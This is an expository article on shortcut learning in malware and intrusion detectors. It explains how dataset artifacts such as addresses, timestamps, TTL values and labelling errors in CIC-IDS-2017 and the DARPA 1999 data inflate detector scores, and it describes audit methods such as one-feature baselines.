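# Shortcuts and dataset artifacts learned by malware and intrusion detectors

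## What a shortcut is and how a detector comes to learn one

Malware and intrusion detectors are programs that label a file, an app or a stretch of network traffic as benign or malicious. The older kind compares files with signatures, which are patterns that analysts have taken from known malware. Developers build a trained detector by collecting and labeling a large set of examples, then fitting a statistical model that reproduces the labels. The model can then label files that no analyst has looked at.

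Trained detectors often score very well in the laboratory, but some do so by relying on traces of how the dataset was assembled, such as the store an app came from or the year a program was compiled, and have learned little about attacks. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, and it also occurs outside security. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining that with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

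### What the three kinds of detector read

Windows programs come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with a DOS header, which is kept only for backward compatibility. Other headers follow, which tell Windows how to load the program. The rest of the file is divided into sections, one of which normally holds the compiled code. Some detectors take a file's raw bytes as input, including the headers. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these detectors. MalConv is a neural network that reads up to the first megabyte of a file, and BBDNN is a deeper network that reads up to the first 100 kilobytes.

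Other Windows detectors work from a fixed list of measurements. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 3.2 million files in six formats, with each PE file converted into 2,568 numbers. Many of these numbers, such as counts of suspicious strings, plausibly relate to what the program does. Others record how and when it was built. The Rich header holds traces of compiling and linking, and the signature features include the date of the most recent signing certificate.

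Android detectors mostly work from the app package without running it. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) extracts the permissions an app requests, its components, its intents (the messages through which apps ask each other for actions), suspicious calls to the operating system, and network addresses written in the code. Each becomes a yes-or-no entry in a list, which the paper cuts from about 500,000 entries to 2,390. The paper also represents the same apps in two ways that take more work to produce, one from running them in a sandbox and one from the graph of which function calls which.

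A network intrusion detector reads packets or, more often, flows. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu et al., 2026) defines a flow as a sequence of packets that share source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol. The standard tool, CICFlowMeter, condenses each flow into 80 statistics, such as its duration, its packet counts and the gaps between packets. Datasets usually include other fields as well. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) groups the 81 usable features of one dataset and finds that only 55 describe how the traffic behaves. The rest are six host addresses, two ports, twelve protocol and application fields, and six absolute timestamps. In a staged experiment, an address identifies the machine assigned to attack, and a timestamp shows when the attack took place. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey,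 warns about the same fields and adds the time-to-live value, a counter in each packet whose starting point depends on the sender's operating system.

### How researchers score a detector

Studies of these detectors often report four measures. Recall is the share of malicious samples that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are malicious. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low.

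Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of malicious samples among those the detector examines. Arp, Quiring and colleagues warn in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that even a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate produces 100 false alarms for every 99 hits if there are 100 benign samples for every malicious one.

### Artifact, spurious correlation, shortcut

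An artifact is a pattern in the data that comes from how the samples were collected, generated, labelled or processed, rather than from malicious behaviour. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that holds in the dataset but is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses an artifact to separate the classes and fails where the artifact no longer correlates with the class.

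Arp and colleagues give the example of an intrusion dataset in which a large fraction of the attacks come from one network region. The address range is the artifact, its link to the label "attack" is the spurious correlation, and a model that flags the range instead of a general attack pattern has learned the shortcut. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged that a fifth had spurious correlations. In some cases they could not tell, because the paper included no attempt to explain the model's decisions.

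A shortcut does harm only when a feature predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it in use. Detectors don't learn to rely on artifacts that are unrelated to the class in the training data, and a feature that predicts the class everywhere and permanently is a good one to learn.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files. An artifact, such as a string left by the tool that unpacked the malware collection, appears in 70% of the malicious files and 2% of the benign ones. A crude detector flags a file if and only if it contains the string. The detector is then used on files with the same ratio of malicious to benign, but nobody has used the unpacking tool on them, so the string appears in 2% of both classes.

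| | In the dataset | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 700 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Benign files flagged | 200 of 10,000 | 200 of 10,000 |
| Recall | 70% | 2% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | 78% | 9% |
| F1 | 74% | 3% |

Precision falls to 9%, which is the base rate (1,000 malicious files in 11,000), so the detector does no better than flagging files at random. The false-positive rate has not changed. An operator who judges the detector by its false alarms sees the same 200 as before and gets no alert for the 980 malicious files it missed.

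The example also shows why a detector learns a shortcut. Supervised training adjusts a model to reduce the number or size of its errors on the labelled examples as far as it can. A model that calls every file benign makes 1,000 errors here, while one that follows the string makes 500 (300 missed malicious files and 200 false alarms). Checking for the string halves the errors, and the error count does not depend on whether the model used the file's behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues argue that discriminative learning in general relies on any features that are sufficient to tell the classes apart in the data at hand.

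A real detector has thousands of features and would not rely on one string alone, but it would still use the string. Seeing the string multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by 35 (70% divided by 2%), and the best possible predictor under the training distribution takes that into account unless the other features already determine whether the file is malicious.

### Why a random split cannot reveal it

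The standard check on a trained model is to set part of the dataset aside at random before training and score the model on that part. Suppose the developers hold back a fifth of the files, 200 malicious and 2,000 benign. On average, 140 of those malicious files and 40 of the benign ones contain the string, so recall is again 70% and precision 78%. Random variation will move the recall by about three percentage points either way, and by less in a larger dataset. Because random assignment puts the artifact in the test set in about the same proportions as in the training set, the shortcut works as well on the test as it did in training.

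Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which tests they pass. Overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on a random held-out set. Shortcuts pass on the held-out set but fail on data that differs systematically from the training data. The intended rule passes both tests. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons using training images in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network easily classifies new images of the same kind, but does no better than chance once the shapes can appear anywhere. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each have solved the original task, so a score on a random split can't show which of them a model uses.

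A random split can also hide problems other than shortcuts, so a lower score on new data does not by itself show that a detector used a shortcut. Kamol and colleagues report an average F1 of about 92% for one tree-based Android detector when the test apps come from the same period as the training apps. The figure is about 40% on apps from later years and about 36% with a longer gap, with large swings from year to year. Artifacts of date may explain some of the drop. But malware families die out and new ones appear, so a detector that had learned only real behaviour would also score lower on later apps.

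### Would a better feature crowd out the shortcut?

A model can rely on an artifact even when other features identify malicious behaviour perfectly. In that case the artifact adds no information, and a model that ignored it could reach zero error. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with a simple simulation in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They generated 1,000 training examples with 300 input numbers each. One number gave the label exactly, another, ten times larger in scale, agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 were noise. A linear model trained in the ordinary way reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On test data where the larger number agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40%, worse than random guessing.

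Of the many perfect solutions, gradient descent, the usual fitting procedure, tends towards the one that separates the classes by a set margin with the smallest weights. A shortcut with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect, so this solution relies on it. The shortcut gets a tenth of the examples wrong, and the model fits those by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the shortcut is strong enough and large enough in scale, even when the model has fewer parameters than there are examples.

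How far this applies to malware detectors is less certain, because the proof covers linear models on simulated data, and many detectors are ensembles of decision trees, which do not fit weights in this way. Trees can reach the same result by a different process, since at each step they choose the split that best separates the classes. Security data also rarely contains a feature that predicts the label perfectly. Without one, the earlier, simpler argument applies: the artifact lowers the error, so training uses it.

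In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on images of handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label. The networks learned the colour shortcut almost at once and came to rely mainly on the digit's shape only later.

Li and colleagues also propose a useful measure of reliance that compares two features directly. For pairs of samples that differ in feature A but agree in feature B, S(A) is the fraction of pairs that get the same output from the model minus the fraction that share a true label. S(B) is defined the same way with A and B swapped. A is a shortcut relative to B if S(A) is smaller than S(B), and the size of the bias is (S(B) − S(A)) / 2. For the crude string detector, A is the leftover string and B is the true behaviour. Two malicious files that differ only in the string get different outputs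 although their labels agree, so S(A) is −1. A malicious and a benign file that both contain the string get the same output although their labels differ, so S(B) is +1. The bias is therefore 1, the maximum. A detector that follows behaviour perfectly scores 0. The measure requires values for B, and nobody has clean values for "malicious behaviour".

### Spurious for what purpose?

The definition of a spurious correlation above contains the phrase "no bearing on the task", so whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the task is. Suppose one app store vets its apps carefully and another barely does so. If a security team receives more apps than it can examine and wants a tool to put the riskiest first, an app's store of origin is sensible evidence, and a tool that ignored it would rank the apps less well. Now suppose a vendor sells the same model as a detector that recognises malicious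 behaviour. The model fails at that task when it passes a malicious app from the careful store and flags a harmless one from the careless store.

Arp and colleagues accept that a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another, and they advise researchers to define the objective in advance and then check whether what the model learned complies with it. Geirhos and colleagues likewise write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang (2024) make the fullest case in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, which examines how 287 machine-learning papers use the word "spurious". Only 12 used it in the textbook statistical sense of a correlation that is not causal. Far more used it for a correlation that did not generalise (126 papers) or was irrelevant to the task (104), while others used it for one that was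 harmful or that a human would not use.

The textbook meaning would not settle the matter anyway. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Bell and Wang point out that a model could predict one from the other fairly well because the link is stable, even though neither causes the other. Requiring a correlation to hold everywhere doesn't help either, because for any correlation one can imagine data in which it fails, so someone has to specify which data matter.

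The opposing view is that some features are irrelevant whatever anyone intends. Perasso and colleagues use domain knowledge to define spurious correlations. Their examples include the DOS header and the slack bytes, which are the padding that a compiler leaves between sections. Neither normally affects what a Windows program does, so it is hard to name a legitimate purpose for a malware detector that relies on them. This argument is persuasive for most files, but malware authors can hide material in the slack bytes, and the content of the padding is then relevant evidence.

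A more practical worry is that developers could redefine their objective to excuse a shortcut. A team that finds its behaviour detector relies on store names could claim it had been building a triage tool all along. Stating the objective beforehand prevents this. A modest objective doesn't make a feature safe either. Even the triage team needs an app's origin to track risk in its own queue as strongly as it did in the training data, and a dataset with benign apps from one store and malware from another will greatly exaggerate that link.

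Attackers can also break the link. When Arp and colleagues trained one Android classifier on such a mixture, the five features that counted most towards "benign" included the address play.google.com, a string that any malware author can add to an app.

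## Tracing how data collection separates the classes

An audit can begin with the dataset's documentation, before anyone trains a model. The auditor traces both classes from their origin to the finished dataset and notes each step that treated benign and malicious samples differently, since any such step may have left an artifact.

### Why security data is prone to artifacts

Mistakes are harder to notice in network traffic datasets than in image datasets, though image datasets have artifacts too, as the hospital X-rays showed. People who label photographs can see whether a picture contains a cat, but nobody can see an attack in a row of 80 flow statistics. To check a label, an analyst has to find the matching packets in the original recording. Flood (2025) calls this search "painful" in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, a thesis on network intrusion detection systems. The analyst must then know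 the protocol well enough to tell what the packets do.

Benign and malicious samples also tend to come from different places. AndroZoo, an archive that many researchers use, held more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources when Arp and colleagues examined it. About 80% of its apps came from Google Play, but 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten antivirus engines came from Chinese stores. If a researcher draws both classes from the archive without looking at origin, the store will largely predict the label.

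Network operators can rarely publish real traffic, because packets contain private information, and they often can't tell which connections were attacks. Most public intrusion datasets therefore come from testbeds, small networks on which researchers run scripts that imitate users and attackers. The researchers choose the machines, attack tools, targets and schedule, and each choice can leave a pattern that identifies one class. In the recent dataset that *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* examines, a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows in six of the seven attack categories. The dataset's makers also recorded each category during a separate period.

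Testbeds produce many rows from very few independent events. The same dataset has 33,814 flows of SQL injection (inserting database commands through a web form), all from six recordings. Suppose a dataset has 80 yes-or-no features, each constant within a recording and equally likely to be yes or no. With three benign and three malicious recordings, the chance that a given feature separates the classes perfectly is 2/2⁶, or 1 in 32, so on average 2.5 of the 80 features will do so by luck. Adding a million flows from the same six recordings would leave that chance at 1 in 32, while using ten recordings of each class would lower it to 2/2²⁰, about one in half a million. Real features vary within a recording, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a Windows detector with 2,568 features has far more that could separate the classes by chance.

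Expert labelling is slow, so dataset makers usually label by rule. They often label files by a vote among antivirus engines, and they usually label testbed traffic by the attacking machine's address and the time of the attack.

The software that turns raw data into features can also add artifacts. For a detector that reads a fixed number of bytes, long files must be cut and short ones padded. If the malware in a collection is mostly smaller than the benign software, the amount of padding indicates the class. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) warns that different tools may compute different values for the same feature from the same traffic. Merging benign traffic from one tool with attacks from another would then separate the classes even if the traffic were identical.

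### How CIC-IDS-2017 was built

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick made CIC-IDS-2017, one of the most widely used intrusion datasets. Several groups have gone back to its raw recordings. Recording ran from 9 a.m. on Monday 3 July 2017 to 5 p.m. on Friday 7 July, with only normal traffic on the Monday and attacks on the other four days (*A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System*, 2025).

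*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) describes the rest of the process. The attackers and victims were on separate networks. Software agents trained on the activity of real users generated the benign traffic. The dataset's makers took the attacks from McAfee's 2016 list of common threats and launched them with automated tools and Python scripts. CICFlowMeter then turned the packets into more than 2.8 million flows, which the makers sorted into one benign class and 14 attack classes by source address, destination address and time.

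The published tables still contained the addresses and timestamps, so a model trained on every column could learn the labelling rule. Engelen and colleagues advise removing those columns, the source port and the flow identifier, and consider it debatable whether to remove the destination port.

### What re-examination found

The largest error was in how CICFlowMeter detected the end of a connection. In TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, each side sends a packet with a FIN flag when it has finished sending, and the connection normally closes only after both have done so. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. The leftover packets, usually an acknowledgement and the second FIN, became a new flow with the same label as the original. These fragments, which Engelen and colleagues call "TCP appendices", made up 25.9% of the dataset and about half of several attack classes.

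The fragments also caused labelling errors. When a fragment timed out, the tool sometimes recorded the next flow with source and destination swapped. The labelling rule depended on direction, so it could mark an attack as benign.

The rule also labelled every connection between attacker and victim during an attack as malicious, whether or not anything malicious took place. Two out of three attempts by infected machines to reach their controller were rejected and carried no botnet commands. The largest attack class, with 230,124 flows, was DoS Hulk, a denial-of-service attack meant to make a server unavailable. It did not work as intended, because the tool should have held connections open but this version asked the server to close them.

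Engelen and colleagues repaired the data in two steps. They first rejoined the fragments to their connections and made the tool recognise resets, the packets that break off a connection. They then relabelled attack flows in which the attacker sent no data as "attempted", except for port scans, which need none. By their class counts, the second step relabelled about 9,100 flows. (Their table gives 447,362 attempted flows, but this looks like a slip because it is exactly the number by which benign flows fell in the first step.) At each stage they trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on 75% of the flows and tested it on the rest, counting attempted attacks as benign.

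| Class | Flows, original | Flows, connections repaired | Flows, empty attacks relabelled | F1, original | F1, connections repaired | F1, empty attacks relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing | 7,934 | 3,984 | 3,973 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
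| Infiltration | 36 | 48 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The weighted average F1 over all classes was 0.99 at every stage. Benign flows and a few huge attack classes dominate it, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have seen no effect.

Repairing the connections lowered the random forest's score for botnet traffic, infiltration and port scans. Engelen and colleagues conclude that the leftover fragments were easier to classify than the real attacks. The model distinguished fragments of different attacks by four features, including header length and the initial window size (how much data a machine will accept at first). In the fragments, these values reflected the attack tool rather than what the attack did.

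The second step raised most of the scores in the table, although cleaning a dataset is usually expected to make the task harder. In the original data, the forest used resets as a shortcut for identifying botnet traffic, so it was recognising failed connections. In the corrected data, the absence of resets became an important sign of botnet traffic. The correction probably helped create that pattern, since it moved the rejected connections into the benign class. An F1 of 0.99 on the corrected data therefore doesn't show that the model has learned how a botnet communicates. The result for cross-site scripting, which plants a script in a web page, is even weaker evidence, because the test set is a quarter of 27 flows, or about seven.

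*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports further flaws in the labels and the packet capture. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found errors in the attacks, features, documentation and labels of both CIC-IDS-2017 and its 2018 successor. In one of the more mundane errors, a stray file with "Copy" in its name put one day's traffic into the next day's folder in the 2018 data, which duplicated flows. *CNS2022 Code* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) includes instructions to delete the file.

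### When the bookkeeping is right but the experiment is narrow

A dataset can have correct flows and correct labels and still contain artifacts. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined seven intrusion datasets and found problems in all of them. They looked for six "smells", a programmers' word for signs of possible bad design: too little variety, features that predict the attack for no good reason, unclear labelling rules, wrong labels, attacks that failed and left only trivial traffic, and variety that comes only from network faults.

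An auditor can copy their manual procedure, which Flood sets out in the thesis. Within each attack class, they grouped flows that had the same destination port and nearly the same number of bytes in each direction. They picked a random flow from each group, found it in the packet recording and checked whether its behaviour matched its label. They also checked whether the attack had finished and whether the groups differed only because of dropped or repeated packets. If a single group held more than a quarter of a class, they judged the class too uniform. Grouping reduces tens of thousands of flows to a manageable number, but it can miss different behaviour that happens to produce the same byte counts.

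In CIC-IDS-2017, every denial-of-service attack targeted the same web page, the default page of the Apache server. In 97% of those flows the server sent back 11,595 bytes, give or take 1%, and no benign flow had that value. A model could therefore detect the attacks by the size of one page. Correcting the flow tool can't remove this artifact, because the packets did contain that many bytes.

Flood also measured uniformity automatically. The method clusters the flows of a class, draws random pairs from each cluster and counts the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95, which means their features have almost the same proportions. In eight of the twelve CIC-IDS-2017 attack classes large enough to score, more than 90% of the pairs in the most uniform cluster exceeded 0.95. The same was true of only one of twelve datasets from a mostly real-world anomaly detection collection. Some attacks are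 repetitive by nature, so a high score doesn't prove a fault, but it is a reason to look at the packets.

### Repaired versions and replacements

*Network Intrusion Datasets* lists two repaired versions of CIC-IDS2017, Improved CIC-IDS2017 and LYCOS-IDS2017, but not everyone uses them. *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (June 2026) still calls CIC-IDS-2017 a top standard and gives the original figure of 2.8 million flows, and its description of the dataset does not mention the errors.

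A repaired version of the dataset may need more cleaning. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026) starts from corrected data and also removes exact duplicates and identical flows with conflicting labels. That leaves 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with about 159,000 in Engelen and colleagues' version. Without this step, a random split would put copies of the same scan in both the training and the test set. The denial-of-service classes hardly shrink, even though those attacks all hit one page. Their flows presumably differ in small details of timing, so they don't count as exact duplicates.

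New datasets can avoid CICFlowMeter's errors by using a different program to extract flows. The GeNIS paper describes one, HERA, which its developers wrote in response to those errors. HIKARI-2021 also used a different extraction program, with the same features as CIC-IDS-2017, but researchers still found columns in it that seem to act as record numbers. Better extraction also doesn't change which machines attacked which others, or when. The dataset in which one machine sent nearly all the attacks is modern, and its auditors compare its dependence on addresses and times with that of the older benchmarks.

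### How often published work is affected

The best-known estimate of how often papers have this problem still comes from Arp and colleagues, who found it in six of 30 papers (20%). They chose the papers from ten years of the four leading security conferences to cover a range of topics, including malware, intrusion detection and online scams. Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third who could settle disputes. The reviewers agreed well before discussion (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

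The 20% figure is probably too low. The reviewers worked from the papers and any published code or data, and did not retrain each model to look for shortcuts. The figure excludes papers in which they could not tell and those they marked "partly present". When they disagreed over whether to mark a paper "present" or "partly present", they gave its authors the benefit of the doubt and chose "partly present". They also found sampling bias, a common cause of spurious correlations, at least partly present in 90% of the papers.

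The sample is also small, and the reviewers picked the 30 papers by hand. Even in a random sample of that size, six cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 39%. The figure is therefore better evidence that good papers have this problem than of how many do.

In a newer count specific to intrusion detection, Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers from 2015 to 2023 that used at least one of their seven datasets. In 28 papers, they found no analysis connecting the features that mattered to how the attacks work, and in two more they found only a partial one. Only one paper clearly did not assume the labels were correct. One author made these judgements, and a second repeated them for a quarter of the papers. Flood acknowledges that it is hard to tell how often the missing checks changed a conclusion.

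*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers on large language models in security from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. It added a category, "likely present", for problems that were highly probable but that the reviewed paper did not prove, and rated spurious correlations as likely present in more than 20% of the papers. The similarity to the earlier 20% means little, since the categories differ and many of the papers are about finding bugs in code or attacking language models.

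### Questions to answer before training

Software can help with the search. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) presents BiasSeeker, which looks for statistical links between the raw bytes of network traffic and the labels before anyone has chosen a model, and applies it to 19 public datasets. Such a tool can find a link, but a person who knows how the data came about still has to decide whether it is spurious. That person should be able to answer these questions:

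- Who collected each class, where, when and with what tools? Is there any source, date or processing step that only one class went through?
- How many independent machines, recordings or malware families does each class contain, as opposed to rows?
- What rule produced the labels, and are the inputs to that rule still among the features?
- Has anyone opened a few samples from every class, in the raw packets or files, to confirm that they do what the label claims?
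- Did the attacks succeed? If not, does the detector's task include recognising failed attempts?
- Does the benign class include ordinary use of the same service, page or program that the attacks targeted?
- Where does the extraction tool cut, pad, split or drop data, and does it do so equally often in both classes?
- Which version of the dataset is this, what errors have others reported in it, and how many exact and near duplicates remain?

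## Checking whether one trivial feature already solves the dataset

Once an auditor has a list of suspicious collection steps, the easiest experiment is to test a detector that should be too simple to work, such as a rule that reads one number per sample. If that rule scores about as well as a large neural network, the network's score is not evidence that it learned anything about attacks.

### How to run the check

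In *Castles Built on Sand*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) test each feature alone with OneR ("one rule"), a very simple model that finds the single threshold that best separates benign from malicious training samples. They score each rule by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random malicious sample above a random benign one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect rule scores 1. The leftover string in the earlier worked example would score 0.84.

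The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove exact duplicates, then split the data as the published detector's developers did.
2. Using only the training part, rank the features by how well each predicts the label alone.
3. Fit a rule to each of the top features and score it on the test part.
4. Compare the best rule with the full detector on the same measure, one attack class at a time.

The ranking should not use the test data, because the best of several thousand features will look good partly by luck.

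A single threshold can miss some artifacts, such as the nearly constant response size in the denial-of-service flows of CIC-IDS-2017. If benign flows lie on both sides of that value, isolating it takes two thresholds, so a small decision tree for each feature is safer. Another option is mutual information, which needs no threshold and measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. *Systematic review and characterisation of malicious industrial network traffic datasets* (2024) uses it to compare datasets. Of the three datasets it examines closely, the five best features in the most complex each score below 0.085 bits, while many features in the simplest score close to 0.7.

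An auditor can also test a whole group of inputs that ought to be useless. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* tests timestamps this way with four types of model. Encrypted content is another candidate, since well-encrypted bytes should look random. *SoK* (2025), a review of encrypted-traffic classifiers, notes that some studies consider such bytes sufficient for classification and that this would suggest a weakness in the encryption. More likely, something else, such as the length of the content, reveals the class.

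### The one-byte detector

The classic case is a dataset that MIT Lincoln Laboratory produced for DARPA, the US defence research agency, by simulating the network of an Air Force base and recording five weeks of traffic. In the 1999 evaluation, eight organisations entered 18 detection systems. They developed the systems on the first three weeks of traffic, and the systems then had to find 201 attacks in the last two weeks with at most 100 false alarms. The top four systems found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect.

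In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) built a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It reads one byte of each incoming SYN packet, which a client sends to open a TCP connection. During training on attack-free traffic, it records which of the 256 possible values occur. After training, it raises an alarm when a new value appears, unless there was another alarm in the previous 60 seconds.

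The researchers used the first two weeks of a recording to choose promising bytes, trained the detector on the third week and tested it on the last two. The recording contained evidence of 177 attacks. They then repeated the test with real traffic mixed in.

| Byte examined | Attacks found / false alarms, simulated traffic | Attacks found / false alarms, real traffic mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Source address, first byte | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
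| Source address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Source address, fourth byte | 71 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| TTL | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 / 0 | 4 / 1,664 |

On the simulated traffic, the third byte of the source address found 45% of the attacks, which was competitive with the leading entrants.

The TTL result came from the layout of the simulation. Several unrelated attacks arrived with TTL values of 126 or 253, which never occurred in the training traffic. Brugger (2007) reports in *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful* that almost all benign packets had 127 or 254. Packets that start at the common values of 128 and 255 have those values after one router, so the attack packets had apparently passed through two. Mahoney and Chan believe the difference arose because the laboratory generated attacks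 and background traffic on different physical machines, even when both used the same source address. Brugger also writes that all the malicious packets had the lower values, but this seems too strong because the TTL rule found only 24 of the 177 attacks.

The source address worked because very few remote clients connected to the simulated network. Its attack-free weeks contained 29 remote client addresses, compared with 24,924 in traffic that Mahoney and Chan recorded at a university department's server. Almost any new address in the simulation therefore belonged to an attacker. The rule even flagged attacks on public web and mail servers, where unfamiliar addresses are normal.

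Other fields were also unnaturally regular. The simulated traffic had 9 TTL values and 7 window sizes, compared with 177 and 523 in the real traffic. The real sample had about four times as many SYN packets, but that doesn't explain why it had so many more addresses. Half of the 29 simulated addresses had appeared within the first 0.1% of the traffic, while more than half of the real ones appeared only in the second half of the recording.

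### What mixing in real traffic did

Mahoney and Chan combined the simulation with an equal number of hours of real traffic from the university server. They shifted the real packets' timestamps so that the server seemed to belong to the simulated network. The simulated traffic has 9 distinct TTL values and the real traffic has 177, so the mixture has between 177 and 186, depending on how many values the two share. The real traffic therefore largely determines what looks unusual.

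With the mixture, the rule based on the third address byte raised no alarms, presumably because real visitors had already used every possible value. The TTL rule found five attacks but raised 43 false alarms. The rule based on the first address byte still found four attacks, all instances of "neptune", which floods a server with connection requests from forged addresses. Those addresses came from unassigned ranges, so these detections depended on the attack's actual behavior.

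They also tested five serious anomaly detectors, four of them their own. Before counting detections, they wrote down which evidence would be legitimate for each type of attack. For example, an unfamiliar source address counted for an attack that forges addresses or targets a service requiring a login, but not for one on a public web server. At a fixed limit on false alarms, the five detectors together made 159 legitimate and 160 questionable detections on the simulated traffic. With real traffic mixed in, they made 82 legitimate and 25 questionable ones. Mixing therefore removed most of the questionable detections. It also removed about half of the legitimate ones, because attacks are harder to find in real traffic.

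The real traffic Mahoney and Chan used came from one server, so they could not test whether destination addresses were an artifact. The traffic also contained some attacks, including 33 suspicious web requests, so the detectors may have learned to accept malicious values. Mahoney and Chan call their criteria for legitimate detections somewhat subjective.

Brugger reports that many security researchers stopped trusting results based only on the DARPA data. Machine-learning researchers kept using KDD Cup '99, a competition dataset derived from the 1998 DARPA data, and Brugger urged them to stop. A cleaned version called NSL-KDD appeared in 2009, and in 2023 D'hooge and colleagues still called it the most studied network intrusion dataset.

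### Newer datasets

D'hooge and colleagues ran OneR on 17 more recent security datasets, including NSL-KDD. They first removed duplicates and any features they had identified as leaking the label. They also averaged the predictions of all the useful one-feature rules to make a slightly stronger baseline.

The most extreme result was for USB-IDS-1, a 2021 dataset of denial-of-service attacks recorded against several defences, where a single comparison on the initial window size in the client's direction scored 0.999. In CIC-MalMem2022, a dataset of memory measurements from infected and clean Windows machines, each of the five best features scored above 0.987, and 51 of the 55 features had some predictive power. Deleting one feature from such data would hardly help, because the two classes differ in almost every measured feature.

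TTL was also predictive in UNSW-NB15, a popular dataset from 2015, where the two best single features were the source's TTL and a count derived from TTL values. Both scored above 0.85. After the leaking features were removed, the best remaining feature scored 0.781.

The same group had already tested destination ports, which researchers often keep after deleting addresses and timestamps. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion* (2022), D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues trained a random forest on the destination port alone, with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, so guessing would be right half the time. It reached 91.8% accuracy on CIC-IDS-2017 and more than 70% on most of the ten datasets. On one set of distributed denial-of-service attacks, its accuracy was only 57.9%. Nearly all of those attacks targeted port 80, which simulated users also used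 for browsing.

How well the port predicts the class depends on which services the dataset's makers chose for the benign traffic. D'hooge and colleagues conclude that researchers should always drop this feature. If both classes use each port in the same proportions, the port is useless, and otherwise it inflates the score. Mahoney and Chan, however, accepted an unusual destination port as legitimate evidence of a port scan. A scan does produce flows to many different ports, but a single flow to an unusual port is not a scan. Counting how many ports each source has tried would capture scanning better than the port number does.

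### Telling an easy task from a leaking dataset

A simple rule can succeed because the task is simple. Some attacks are noisy enough that a good detector needs only one measurement to find them. An auditor cannot tell from the score alone whether the task is simple or the rule exploits a dataset artifact, but further questions can help.

The most useful test is whether the attack has to produce the telltale value. Neptune needs forged addresses, for example, but no attack needs a TTL of 126. If an attacker could change the value without hindering the attack, or if ordinary users would produce it on another network, the feature is probably an artifact. Before looking at the results, the auditor should write down which reasons for a feature separating attacks from normal traffic are acceptable, as Mahoney and Chan did.

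It also helps to test features on more varied data. D'hooge and colleagues scored individual features on distributed denial-of-service attacks, first in the corrected version of CIC-IDS-2017 and then in a pool of several datasets from the same institute. The five best features scored 0.993 to 0.998 on the single dataset but only 0.702 to 0.728 on the pool, so the near-perfect rules were specific to one experiment. For password guessing, the best features scored above 0.95 in both cases. This is some evidence that the task is easy, though the datasets may share artifacts because the same institute made them.

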